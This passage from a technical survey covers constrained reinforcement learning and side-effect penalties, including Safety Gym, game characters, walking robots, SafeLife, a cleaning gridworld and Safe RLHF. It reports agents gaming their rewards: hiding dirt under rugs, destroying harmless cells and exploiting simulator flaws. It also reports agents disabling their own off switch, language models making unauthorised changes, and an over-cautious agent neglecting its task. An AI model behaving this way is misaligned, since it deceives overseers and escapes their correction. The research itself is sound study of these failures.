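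The table shows the return in five of the 16 comparisons, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Plain update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Half-cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

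No method was consistently best. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the plain update had the highest return in seven comparisons, the PID update in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining comparison, all three exceeded the limit. Overall, the fixed weight and the PID update each exceeded the limit seven times, and the plain update four times.

The fixed weight often missed its target by a wide margin, even though Spoor and colleagues chose it from 250 runs per task. At a limit of 25, the ant's weight reduced the cost to 0.5 and the return to far below zero. Results also varied widely between runs with the same weight. The half-cheetah's cost at its chosen weight averaged 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the smoothing they applied to such noisy data. The adjustable multipliers came about as close to the limit,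 or closer, without a search over weights, which supports the practical half of the 2019 argument. The advantage is less clear than in Ramirez and colleagues' classifier experiment, because average costs still exceeded the limit in many comparisons.

The results also depend on where the designer sets the limit. On the circle task, tightening the limit below about 20 greatly reduces the robot's return, while loosening it above 20 increases it only slightly. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several limits. Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average stays within it, so they also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

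Their verdict on PID control is provisional because they tried only one configuration, with no derivative term and a K<sub>P</sub> of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues used K<sub>P</sub> values of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, and strong damping might have performed better.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) later compared two ways of making an agent safer after training. The agent's network no longer changes once it is in use, but the agent adapts to a new task by taking in the record of its earlier attempts. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues multiplied the probability of each action by e<sup>−λ × predicted cost</sup> and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With a multiplier λ of 1, the probability of an action with a predicted cost of 1, relative to an action with no predicted cost, falls to 37% of what it was. They either kept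 λ fixed at a value chosen on training tasks or adjusted it after every episode according to how far the cost was above or below the budget.

| Task | Fixed λ: return, cost, episodes over budget | Adjusted λ: return, cost, episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden goal | 0.831, 3.47, 19.0% | 0.832, 3.45, 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.150, 10.17, 13.7% | 0.164, 9.69, 13.7% |
| Car robot | 0.484, 13.29, 18.7% | 0.461, 11.80, 16.4% |
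| Half-cheetah | 220.8, 3.94, 18.0% | 218.5, 3.59, 15.8% |
| Ant | 274.4, 3.49, 17.4% | 286.4, 4.08, 18.4% |

The adjusted penalty led to a lower cost than the fixed one on the four tasks other than the ant, though the difference on the grid was slight. On the ant, the fixed penalty was safer, but its return was about 4% lower. On training tasks, the adjusted penalty had also risen above the fixed one for the Point robot, the Car robot and the half-cheetah, so part of its advantage there may come from the larger penalty rather than the adjustment. Kwon and colleagues trained each model only three times.

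The results also show why one safety figure is not enough. The ant with the adjusted λ went over budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for the same kind of agent without the extra penalty. But when it did go over, it exceeded the budget by about 12 on average instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was the same.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

All these experiments assume that the cost function measures the right things. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that choosing what to measure is the hard part. They argue that a designer who cannot write a reward function without mistakes will probably make mistakes in the cost function too, so a constraint only moves the problem. Many safety researchers would prefer the agent to learn what people want from human judgements, without a handwritten list of forbidden behaviour.

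Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from human judgements, since an agent can learn a cost function from those judgements just as it can learn a reward function. They also expect keeping the two functions separate to help. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs, so a robot could reuse the learned rule. They conjecture that an agent can learn its "dos" and "don'ts" more easily if they are separate, and will obey the safety rules more reliably.

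This is a reason to keep cost separate from reward, but it does not answer the objection that the cost itself may be wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest that constraints may solve the problem of agents exploiting loopholes. However, their robot experiments measured only torque and reward, so they would not have detected a robot that reduced torque in some undesirable way. Similarly, if the cost in a Safety Gym course does not count a vase, a robot can smash the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety score, whether it was trained with a constraint or a penalty.

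Ray and colleagues proposed a test of their claim that safety rules carry over to new tasks, but left the experiment to others. A robot would learn one task under a set of rules, then a new task under the same rules, and researchers would check whether it forgets the rules while learning the new task.

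## Game characters with several rules to follow

Safety Gym counts every kind of unsafe contact towards a single cost, so each robot had only one limit to meet. A character in a video game may have several rules to follow, each with its own limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained such characters at Ubisoft La Forge, a games company's research lab. They argue for constraints because a designer can easily say how often a character may do something, but cannot easily guess the penalty weight that would produce that frequency.

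### One task and five rules

In a small test world called the Arena, the character has to reach a green tile. Arriving earns 1 and ends the episode, and getting closer to the tile earns a little. The character can move, turn, jump and recharge its energy, and it has to follow five rules:

| Rule | How often the character may break it |
|---|---|
| Look at a marker | 10% of the time |
| Stay on the ground | 40% |
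| Keep out of lava | 1% |
| Keep to a speed limit | 1% |
| Keep energy above a minimum | 1% |

Some rules interfere with the task more than others. A character that has to stay on the ground still learns quickly to reach the tile, while one that has to avoid lava finds the task much harder.

### The search for penalty weights

Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties. For each rule they chose seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent per combination of weights for 3 million steps.

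| Rules | Training runs | Runs that met the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With only the marker rule, even the smallest weight was enough. Adding the lava rule left only two good pairs of weights, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. This ruled out five of the seven marker weights, so a designer who had already chosen a marker weight would probably have had to change it.

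If a designer tries n weights for each of k rules, the search takes n<sup>k</sup> runs. With seven weights per rule, four rules take 2,401 runs and five take 16,807. At 3 million steps per run, the five-rule search would take about 50 billion steps.

This somewhat overstates the work needed to tune penalties, because nobody has to search a full grid. Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help. Suitable weights may also exist despite the 343 failures, because the grid was coarse and each agent trained for less than a third as long as the constrained agents that later had to follow all five rules.

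### Limits stated as frequencies

The constrained alternative is a Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each rule. Roy and colleagues restrict each cost to 1 for a step in which the character breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time in which the character breaks the rule, and the designer can write the limit as a percentage. The algorithm measures this share over the latest 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit on time in lava allows 20 steps there.

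This saves the designer from guessing a limit in unfamiliar units. In earlier work with other kinds of cost, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs to expect.

Yes-or-no costs also make it easy to reverse a rule. If a designer penalises jumping and later wants the character to jump more, turning the penalty into a bonus could teach the character to delay reaching the tile to collect more bonuses. With a yes-or-no cost, the designer instead swaps the 0 and the 1, and the rule still works as a limit.

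### Keeping the multipliers in proportion

If the character takes a long time to learn to obey a rule, an ordinary multiplier can grow so large that each update changes the policy drastically and training breaks down.

Roy and colleagues prevent this by giving each rule a score that rises and falls as a multiplier would. The main reward has a fixed score. They then use softmax to convert all the scores into weights that add up to 1.

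For example, if there are five rules, the reward's score is set to 0, and the rules' scores are also 0, each rule and the reward have a weight of 1/6. If the lava rule's score then rises to 5, its weight becomes 96.7%, and the other four rules and the reward get 0.65% each. A rule that the character keeps breaking can therefore dominate training for a while, but it cannot make the updates grow without limit.

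Roy and colleagues tested normalisation by giving a character the impossible rule of never touching the ground, then replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing, the network's estimates of future reward and cost became very inaccurate, and the character's performance collapsed. With normalisation, training remained stable.

### A constraint against giving up

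Normalisation creates a new problem. While the character is struggling with lava, the reward in the example has a weight of only 0.65%, so the character has little reason to look for the tile.

Roy and colleagues therefore add success at the task as another constraint, requiring the character to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes. While the character falls short, the weight of this constraint rises, as it does for the other constraints. But the character only gets credit under this constraint when it reaches the tile, which an untrained character rarely does. So whenever this constraint's weight is larger than the main reward's own weight, they also apply it to the main reward, which includes small amounts for getting closer to the tile. They call the result a *bootstrap constraint*.

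Suppose the lava rule and the success constraint each have a score of 3, and the other four rules and the reward each have a score of 0. The reward's own weight is 2.2%, but the success constraint gives it a weight of 44.5%. Once the character meets every limit, the scores fall and the reward's own weight applies again.

They compared four versions, training each five times for 10 million steps:

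| Version | Does the character complete the task? | Does it follow the five rules? |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Yes, after little training | No, it breaks all five |
| Five rules | No | Yes |
| Five rules and a success constraint | Yes | Yes |
| Five rules and a bootstrap constraint | Yes, after much less training than with the plain success constraint | Yes |

The second version was over-cautious, neglecting its task to avoid breaking the rules. The same method had worked with each rule separately. With all five, the character settled into behaviour that satisfied them and could hardly change it without breaking one. The success constraint gave the character a reason to break rules for a while during training and learn to obey them later.

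A five-rule run took about 1% as many steps as the failed search over 343 combinations. However, Roy and colleagues had to tune some of the method's own settings. When they updated the multipliers too often, using data from older policies, the multipliers overshot.

### A larger world

The second test world, OpenWorld, is closer to a commercial game. It has mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings, lava and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. Roy and colleagues dropped the speed limit, tightened the lava limit to 0.1% and required the character to reach its goal in at least 80% of episodes. Within 50 million steps, the character completed the task and obeyed the four remaining rules. The researchers did not test fixed penalties in OpenWorld, so the result shows that the method works on a larger map but not how much better it is than a penalty.

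### Rules that conflict or miss the point

Roy and colleagues note that a limit describes the character's behaviour only if training finds a policy that meets it. Sometimes no such policy exists. If every route to the tile led through lava for 5% of the trip, the character could not reach the tile in 99% of episodes and also keep its time in lava to 1%. Both scores would keep rising, and the character would end up with a compromise nobody had chosen. The designer would have to relax one of the rules.

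A permitted frequency is also an average across games, so a character can meet the 1% limit and still occasionally spend half a game in lava.

The rules can also have loopholes. The marker rule tests whether the marker is inside a fixed cone in front of the character so, as described, a character facing the marker through a building's wall would pass. Roy and colleagues report how often the characters broke the written rules, which would not reveal this behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the game experiments, Roy (2024) concludes that reward design has no universal solution and that designers have to choose tools for each application.

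### Walking robots with eleven limits

Some requirements do not suit a yes-or-no test. A walking robot should not let its feet slip, but on slippery ground a foot may slide a little whatever the robot does. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two kinds of constraint. Six of its eleven constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the robot's trunk touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as the speed at which the feet slide.

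They enforce the limits with a logarithm instead of a multiplier. For each limit, they add log(limit − cost) / 100 to the score, which falls more and more steeply as the cost approaches the limit. But an untrained robot breaks many of the limits, which makes limit − cost negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. So they set a temporary limit just above the robot's current cost and tighten it as the robot improves. For example, if the trunk touches the ground in 40% of steps and the real limit is 2.5%, the temporary limit is 40.05%.

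Three later projects also replaced some reward terms with constraints: *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025), *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how many weighted terms each approach had. A designer who changes one weighted term may have to adjust the others.

| Work | Robot | Weighted terms without constraints | Weighted terms with constraints | Constraints |
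|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Seven legged robots | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Ishihara and colleagues | Robot with six wheeled legs | 2 | 0 | 2 to 5 kinds |
| Huang and colleagues | Small humanoid | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Kordos and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Constraints do not always reduce the number of values a designer has to set. Kim and colleagues replaced 12 weights with 3 weights and 11 limits. But an engineer can choose a limit in metres per second without knowing the other limits, and Kim and colleagues took the limits on joint speed and torque from the robots' specifications.

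One team compared penalties with constraints on a simulated robot that slipped, hit the ground with its body and did not trot as intended. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of training. The team raised the penalties for body contact and slipping from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, but the highest slipping penalty made the robot worse at its main task, so they reduced it to 1,000. The penalty that finally corrected the gait made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, they needed three rounds, one for each problem. This is a single demonstration by researchers who favour constraints. It also shows that tuning one weight after another can take far fewer than 343 runs for three rules.

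The constraints also transferred better to other robots. When Kim and colleagues applied one robot's settings to a robot twice as heavy, the heavier robot still followed speed commands well with constraints but did much worse without them. Across all seven robots, they changed only one reward weight, though they also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size and build.

### How many rules are too many?

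Huang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to use less energy while walking. They tried nine weights for an energy penalty, and each one either saved too little energy or made the robot unstable. A limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode worked, but they had to compare five limits to find it.

Huang and colleagues' humanoid robot performed best with two constraints, on energy and on the symmetry of its steps. With five, it fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the limit on collisions between its body parts. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways to stay upright than a four-legged robot, so extra constraints restrict it too much. But the two-legged robot that Kim and colleagues trained in simulation met all eleven of its limits, so the number of constraints cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also suspect that their robot's inputs made collisions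 between its body parts hard to predict.

Ishihara and colleagues went furthest by removing the reward altogether. Their robot had to stand up, and the multipliers balanced constraints on its final pose, on falling and, in the full version, on other hazards. The robot succeeded with this method but failed with five hand-designed reward functions, though they do not claim that every reward function would fail. They acknowledge that the approach does not suit tasks with no threshold to specify, such as walking as fast as possible.

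Kordos and colleagues ran the most direct test of penalties against constraints on a walking robot. Their constraints limit quantities such as joint torque. When the robot exceeds a limit, it loses up to a quarter of the reward for that step and of the credit for later ones. This loss is a fraction of the reward, so nobody has to adjust it when the reward's scale changes. They also tested ordinary penalties on the same excess, but only one of the three weights they tried led to a stable trot. Even then, the robot exceeded its torque limit about 15 times as often as the constrained one. Three weights is a small search, and a separate weight for each limit might have done better than one shared by all of them.

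They also tested constraints on walking style, such as how long each foot should stay in the air. These constraints made the robot use about 50% more energy on flat ground and handle rough terrain less well. The result supports Ramirez and colleagues' view that a constraint is a poor way to express a preference.

Without enforced hardware limits, the robot learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. It made progress over rough ground with movements a real robot could not safely perform, and it broke its most frequently violated limit in 53% of steps. The constraints reduced this to 0.5%, and the best penalty reduced it to 1.9%.

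## Penalties for side effects and the new misbehaviour they caused

In every case so far, somebody had written down what the agent should avoid. An agent has no reason to spare anything else, such as the uncounted vases in Safety Gym. Researchers call unintended damage of this kind a *side effect*. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds, Leike, Martic and colleagues describe writing out every safety constraint as laborious and brittle, and call for a general rule against side effects instead.

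Current AI systems still cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the requested goal, the figure was still 12.8%.

The first general rule researchers tried was a penalty on change itself. Under this rule, the designer doesn't have to list vases, furniture and files, but does have to define what counts as change.

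### Changed compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the definition into two choices. The *baseline* is the state of the world that counts as unchanged. The *deviation measure* turns the difference between the current state and the baseline into a number. At every step, the agent receives

reward − w × deviation from the baseline.

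They compared three baselines:

| Baseline | What counts as unchanged |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in the last step |

The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, is 0 if the agent can still return the world to the baseline and 1 if it can't, ignoring how long the return takes. *Relative reachability* is instead the fraction of possible world states that the agent has put out of reach. A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both, but relative reachability is 0.5 for one vase, because two states remain within reach, and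 0.75 for both, because only one does.

Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because they considered a constraint too inflexible to serve as a general rule. If an agent must always be able to restore the starting state, it can never make an omelette, however large the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. With a suitable penalty weight, the agent would break eggs to make an omelette but would not break a vase to save a few seconds. This objection applies to a constraint that allows no irreversible change. A looser limit would permit the omelette, but the designer would have to know how much change each task requires, and the agent could still break vases if the task didn't use up the limit.

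### Three bad incentives

Krakovna and colleagues tested for three ways a penalty on change can go wrong, each in a small grid world that they built or borrowed.

**Interference** means preventing a change that the agent did not cause. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square for a reward of 50. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the dish. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi.

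**Offsetting** means undoing the result of the task to cancel the penalty. In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. An inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing. The vase breaks in that world, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If this subtracts 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can keep its 50 points and avoid most of the 15-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Agents trained with discounted versions of this penalty did so.

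**Insensitivity to magnitude** means that the penalty is the same for a little damage as for a lot. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both and the agent takes the shorter route.

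| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | takes the dish | saves the vase | pushes right |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | pushes right |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | saves the vase | wedges the box |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | saves the vase | pushes right |

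The stepwise baseline removes the incentives for interference and offsetting. If the agent does nothing for one step, the sushi keeps moving towards the customer, so letting it pass does not count as a deviation. In the Vase world, the agent is penalized for lifting the vase when it receives the reward of 50. From then on, the baseline includes the saved vase, so putting it back on the belt would be a new change and would be penalized too.

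The researchers chose the weight for each penalty in each world by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of good behaviour. That measure counted the damage they were testing for, so a designer who can't list the side effects could not tune the weight this way. The later *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used the largest weight at which the agent could still complete its task, which requires no such list.

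### What the stepwise baseline misses

Some damage happens long after the action that caused it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing in the step before the vase lands would not save it. Users of the stepwise baseline therefore compare two predicted futures after each action, one with the action and one without it.

This creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent that has to go to the shop. When it opens the front door, it is penalised at once for a vase that the wind is predicted to knock over. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a similar example of a car approaching a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving by default, so the penalty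 gives it no reason to brake.

Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was meant to eliminate. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, and preserve effects that were the purpose of the task, such as a saved vase. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such a reward may outweigh real side effects, that many tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would gain by preventing anyone from switching it off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

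Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a driving agent stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty against that baseline. The forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* argues that an agent can defeat every penalty that uses a stepwise baseline by creating a second agent, which can then gain powers that the penalty would keep the first from acquiring.

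### SafeLife: destroying what grows

Relative reachability requires the agent to know which states it can reach from which others. This is feasible on a small grid, but the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable as the grid grows. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three, so small disturbances can spread a long way.

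The agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells next to it. It earns 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, or 3 for each new cell it creates in a marked area. Fragile green patterns lie nearby, but damaging them doesn't change the reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley used a simple penalty with the starting state as its baseline. The agent loses w points when a cell changes from its starting state and gets them back when the cell returns to that state. Cells that contain the agent or its goals are exempt. The researchers chose this baseline partly because it does not require simulating what would have happened without the agent, and they expected it to do badly in levels that change by themselves.

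The table gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns and, in levels with spawners, to yellow ones. Damage is scaled by the maximum possible in each level.

| Weight | Create, no spawners: task, green | Remove, no spawners: task, green | Create, spawners: task, green, yellow | Remove, spawners: task, green, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.27, 0.09 | 0.76, 0.28, 0.09 |
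| 0.5 | 0.48, 0.33 | 0.70, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.22, 0.09 | 0.70, 0.23, **0.91** |
| 1 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.10, **0.87** |
| 1.5 | 0.26, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.10 | not tested | not tested |

Without spawners, a higher penalty weight generally protected the green patterns but reduced performance on the task. A weight of 1 looked like a reasonable compromise, though the agents still did considerable damage. With spawners, agents trained with a weight of 1.5 did almost nothing useful.

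The most striking result is the damage to yellow cells, shown in the last column. An undisturbed level scores about 0.1 because the yellow cells are random, so the agent with no penalty had left them practically untouched. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the damage rose to 0.91. Each new yellow cell differs from the starting state and subtracts half a point, which the agent recovers by removing the cell. Clearing two yellow cells is therefore worth as much as clearing one of the red cells it was meant to remove. Wainwright and Eckersley add that in an otherwise empty area, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns.

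This is the same interference as in the Sushi world, on a larger scale, and the penalty itself caused it. The designers wanted the agent to disturb as little as possible, but their rule rewards it for stopping a natural process. Replacing the penalty weight with a limit on the number of changed cells would not help, because the spawners would push that number towards the limit whatever the agent did, and the agent would have to destroy their output to stay below it.

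The penalty also made agents much slower to finish the removal levels with spawners. Agents with no penalty took 131 steps on average, while those with a penalty weight of 0.5 took 988, close to the cut-off of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute this to the heavy penalties that spawners bring soon after each level begins, which discourage the agent from moving on to the next one.

In a navigation task, the agent only had to find the exit. It could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon grow back. A penalty weight of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green patterns. The agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so its design may explain part of this failure.

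A finer search over penalty weights did not find a good one. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, reports that in removal levels the exact weight hardly mattered until about 0.35. Above that, performance collapsed before damage fell, so no weight in between gave a good result on both. In creation levels, every agent scored worse than one that did nothing, on a scale that subtracts heavily for side effects.

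Lindner and colleagues explain why an inaction baseline does not solve this problem in a chaotic world. Any ordinary movement eventually makes the world very different from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so a large penalty weight stops the agent from moving. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent moves again, the penalty may be too small to prevent serious damage, because it does not distinguish damage from harmless changes.

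### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Attainable utility preservation* measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. The designer gives the agent one or more extra goals, which need not have anything to do with its task. For each, the agent estimates Q, the total discounted reward it could collect if it took a certain action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It then receives

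reward − w × average of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|.

Suppose the agent could earn 8 on an extra goal after doing nothing and 3 after trampling a pattern. At a weight of 0.1, trampling subtracts 0.5 from its reward. Pacing up and down changes Q very little, so it adds almost no penalty. The penalty uses the absolute value of the change, so it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions did not. However, penalizing both directions also discourages changes people would welcome.

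*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the reward for the extra goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning to estimate Q before training on its real task. During this training, the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

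| Task | Reward | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

With spawners, the agent trained with Turner and colleagues' penalty earned more reward than the unpenalised agent and did less than half the damage. The agent trained with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty also helped the agent learn faster. In the two other tasks with the weaker results, the starting-state penalty protected green patterns better, but its agents earned less reward.

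The weight still affected the agent's behaviour. In a separate test with final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher weights, like the penalised agents in μRTS.

The results have two other limits. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and damage tended to rise with the number of levels. They also measured damage only to green cells, so their score left out any damage to yellow ones.

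A recent successor, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), replaces the fixed weight with one that rises after each violation and falls otherwise, to hold the violation rate at a chosen level, much as the Lagrangian method does. This requires someone who can recognise a violation when it happens.

### A cleaning robot with a known loophole

A designer who already knows the loophole can write a cost function for it directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a 5×5 grid with four units of dirt and a bin. A robot can vacuum up dirt one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Covering a unit of dirt and vacuuming it up both raise the reading by 1, but only delivering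 it to the bin achieves what the designer wants.

Osei first trained a robot on the sensor reading alone. For a second robot, Osei added a penalty of 1 for each unit it covered and a penalty of 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of the 40-step episode.

| | Sensor only | Sensor and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
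| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

(The first robot's figures do not fit together. The reading starts at 20, so 23 means that three units had disappeared from view, but the paper accounts for only two.)

The second robot stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four units. Osei writes that it also stopped picking up dirt without delivering it, but the robot had a cost of 1 and had covered no dirt, so it was still holding one unit at the end. The fourth unit stayed on the floor.

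The second robot's training used a fixed penalty weight of 2 and no cost limit, although Osei calls the robot constrained. Covering a unit of dirt earned 1 from the sensor and lost 2 through the penalty, so leaving the dirt alone was better. The robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were essential, because when newer data gradually overwrote them in an earlier version, the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first robot. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself. It is also very small, with one layout and one reported final episode for each robot.

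The more interesting part is a proof about the cost. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + cost.

For the second robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. If a real constraint held the cost at or below K in every episode, the robot would always deliver at least the rise in the reading minus K. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train a robot under such a constraint. A robot that never moved would satisfy it too.

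The guarantee depends on the designer knowing every way to fool the sensor. Suppose Osei had not thought of the rugs and had counted only undelivered loads. A robot that covered all four units would then get the highest possible reading at a cost of zero, which satisfies any limit. The equation would need another term for dirt hidden in ways nobody had counted, and the designer would have no measurement of it. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at finding such gaps in both constraints and penalties.

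A general penalty on side effects might not have stopped the robot from covering dirt with rugs either. A unit of dirt can be on the floor, under a rug, inside the robot or in the bin. Dirt on the floor can still end up in any of these four places. The robot cannot lift a rug or empty the bin, so covering the dirt and putting it in the bin each rule out the other three places. Relative reachability, ignoring travel time, therefore gives both the same total penalty, and covering the dirt takes fewer steps.

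## Language models trained to be helpful within a harm limit

The designer of a cleaning robot can count units of hidden dirt, but nobody has a formula for the harm in a piece of text. Ray and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent could learn its cost function from human judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues used a cost function learned this way in *Safe RLHF* (2023) to train a language model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on average harm.

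### How human preferences become a reward

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. Developers first train it to imitate existing text, then to imitate examples of good answers.

Next comes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R such that

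probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(R(A) − R(B))</sup>).

A lead of 1 point means people prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model's probabilities, which helps keep the text fluent. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*.

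A single overall preference between answers combines judgements of helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If somebody asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

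### A cost model with a zero point

The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The harm rankings trained a *cost model*, which also needed a point at which harm begins, because a limit makes no sense without one. Annotators therefore marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and privacy violation. The cost model learned to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost:

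probability that an answer is harmful = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−cost</sup>).

A cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of harm, and a cost of −3 corresponds to a 5% probability. A version trained on rankings alone correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

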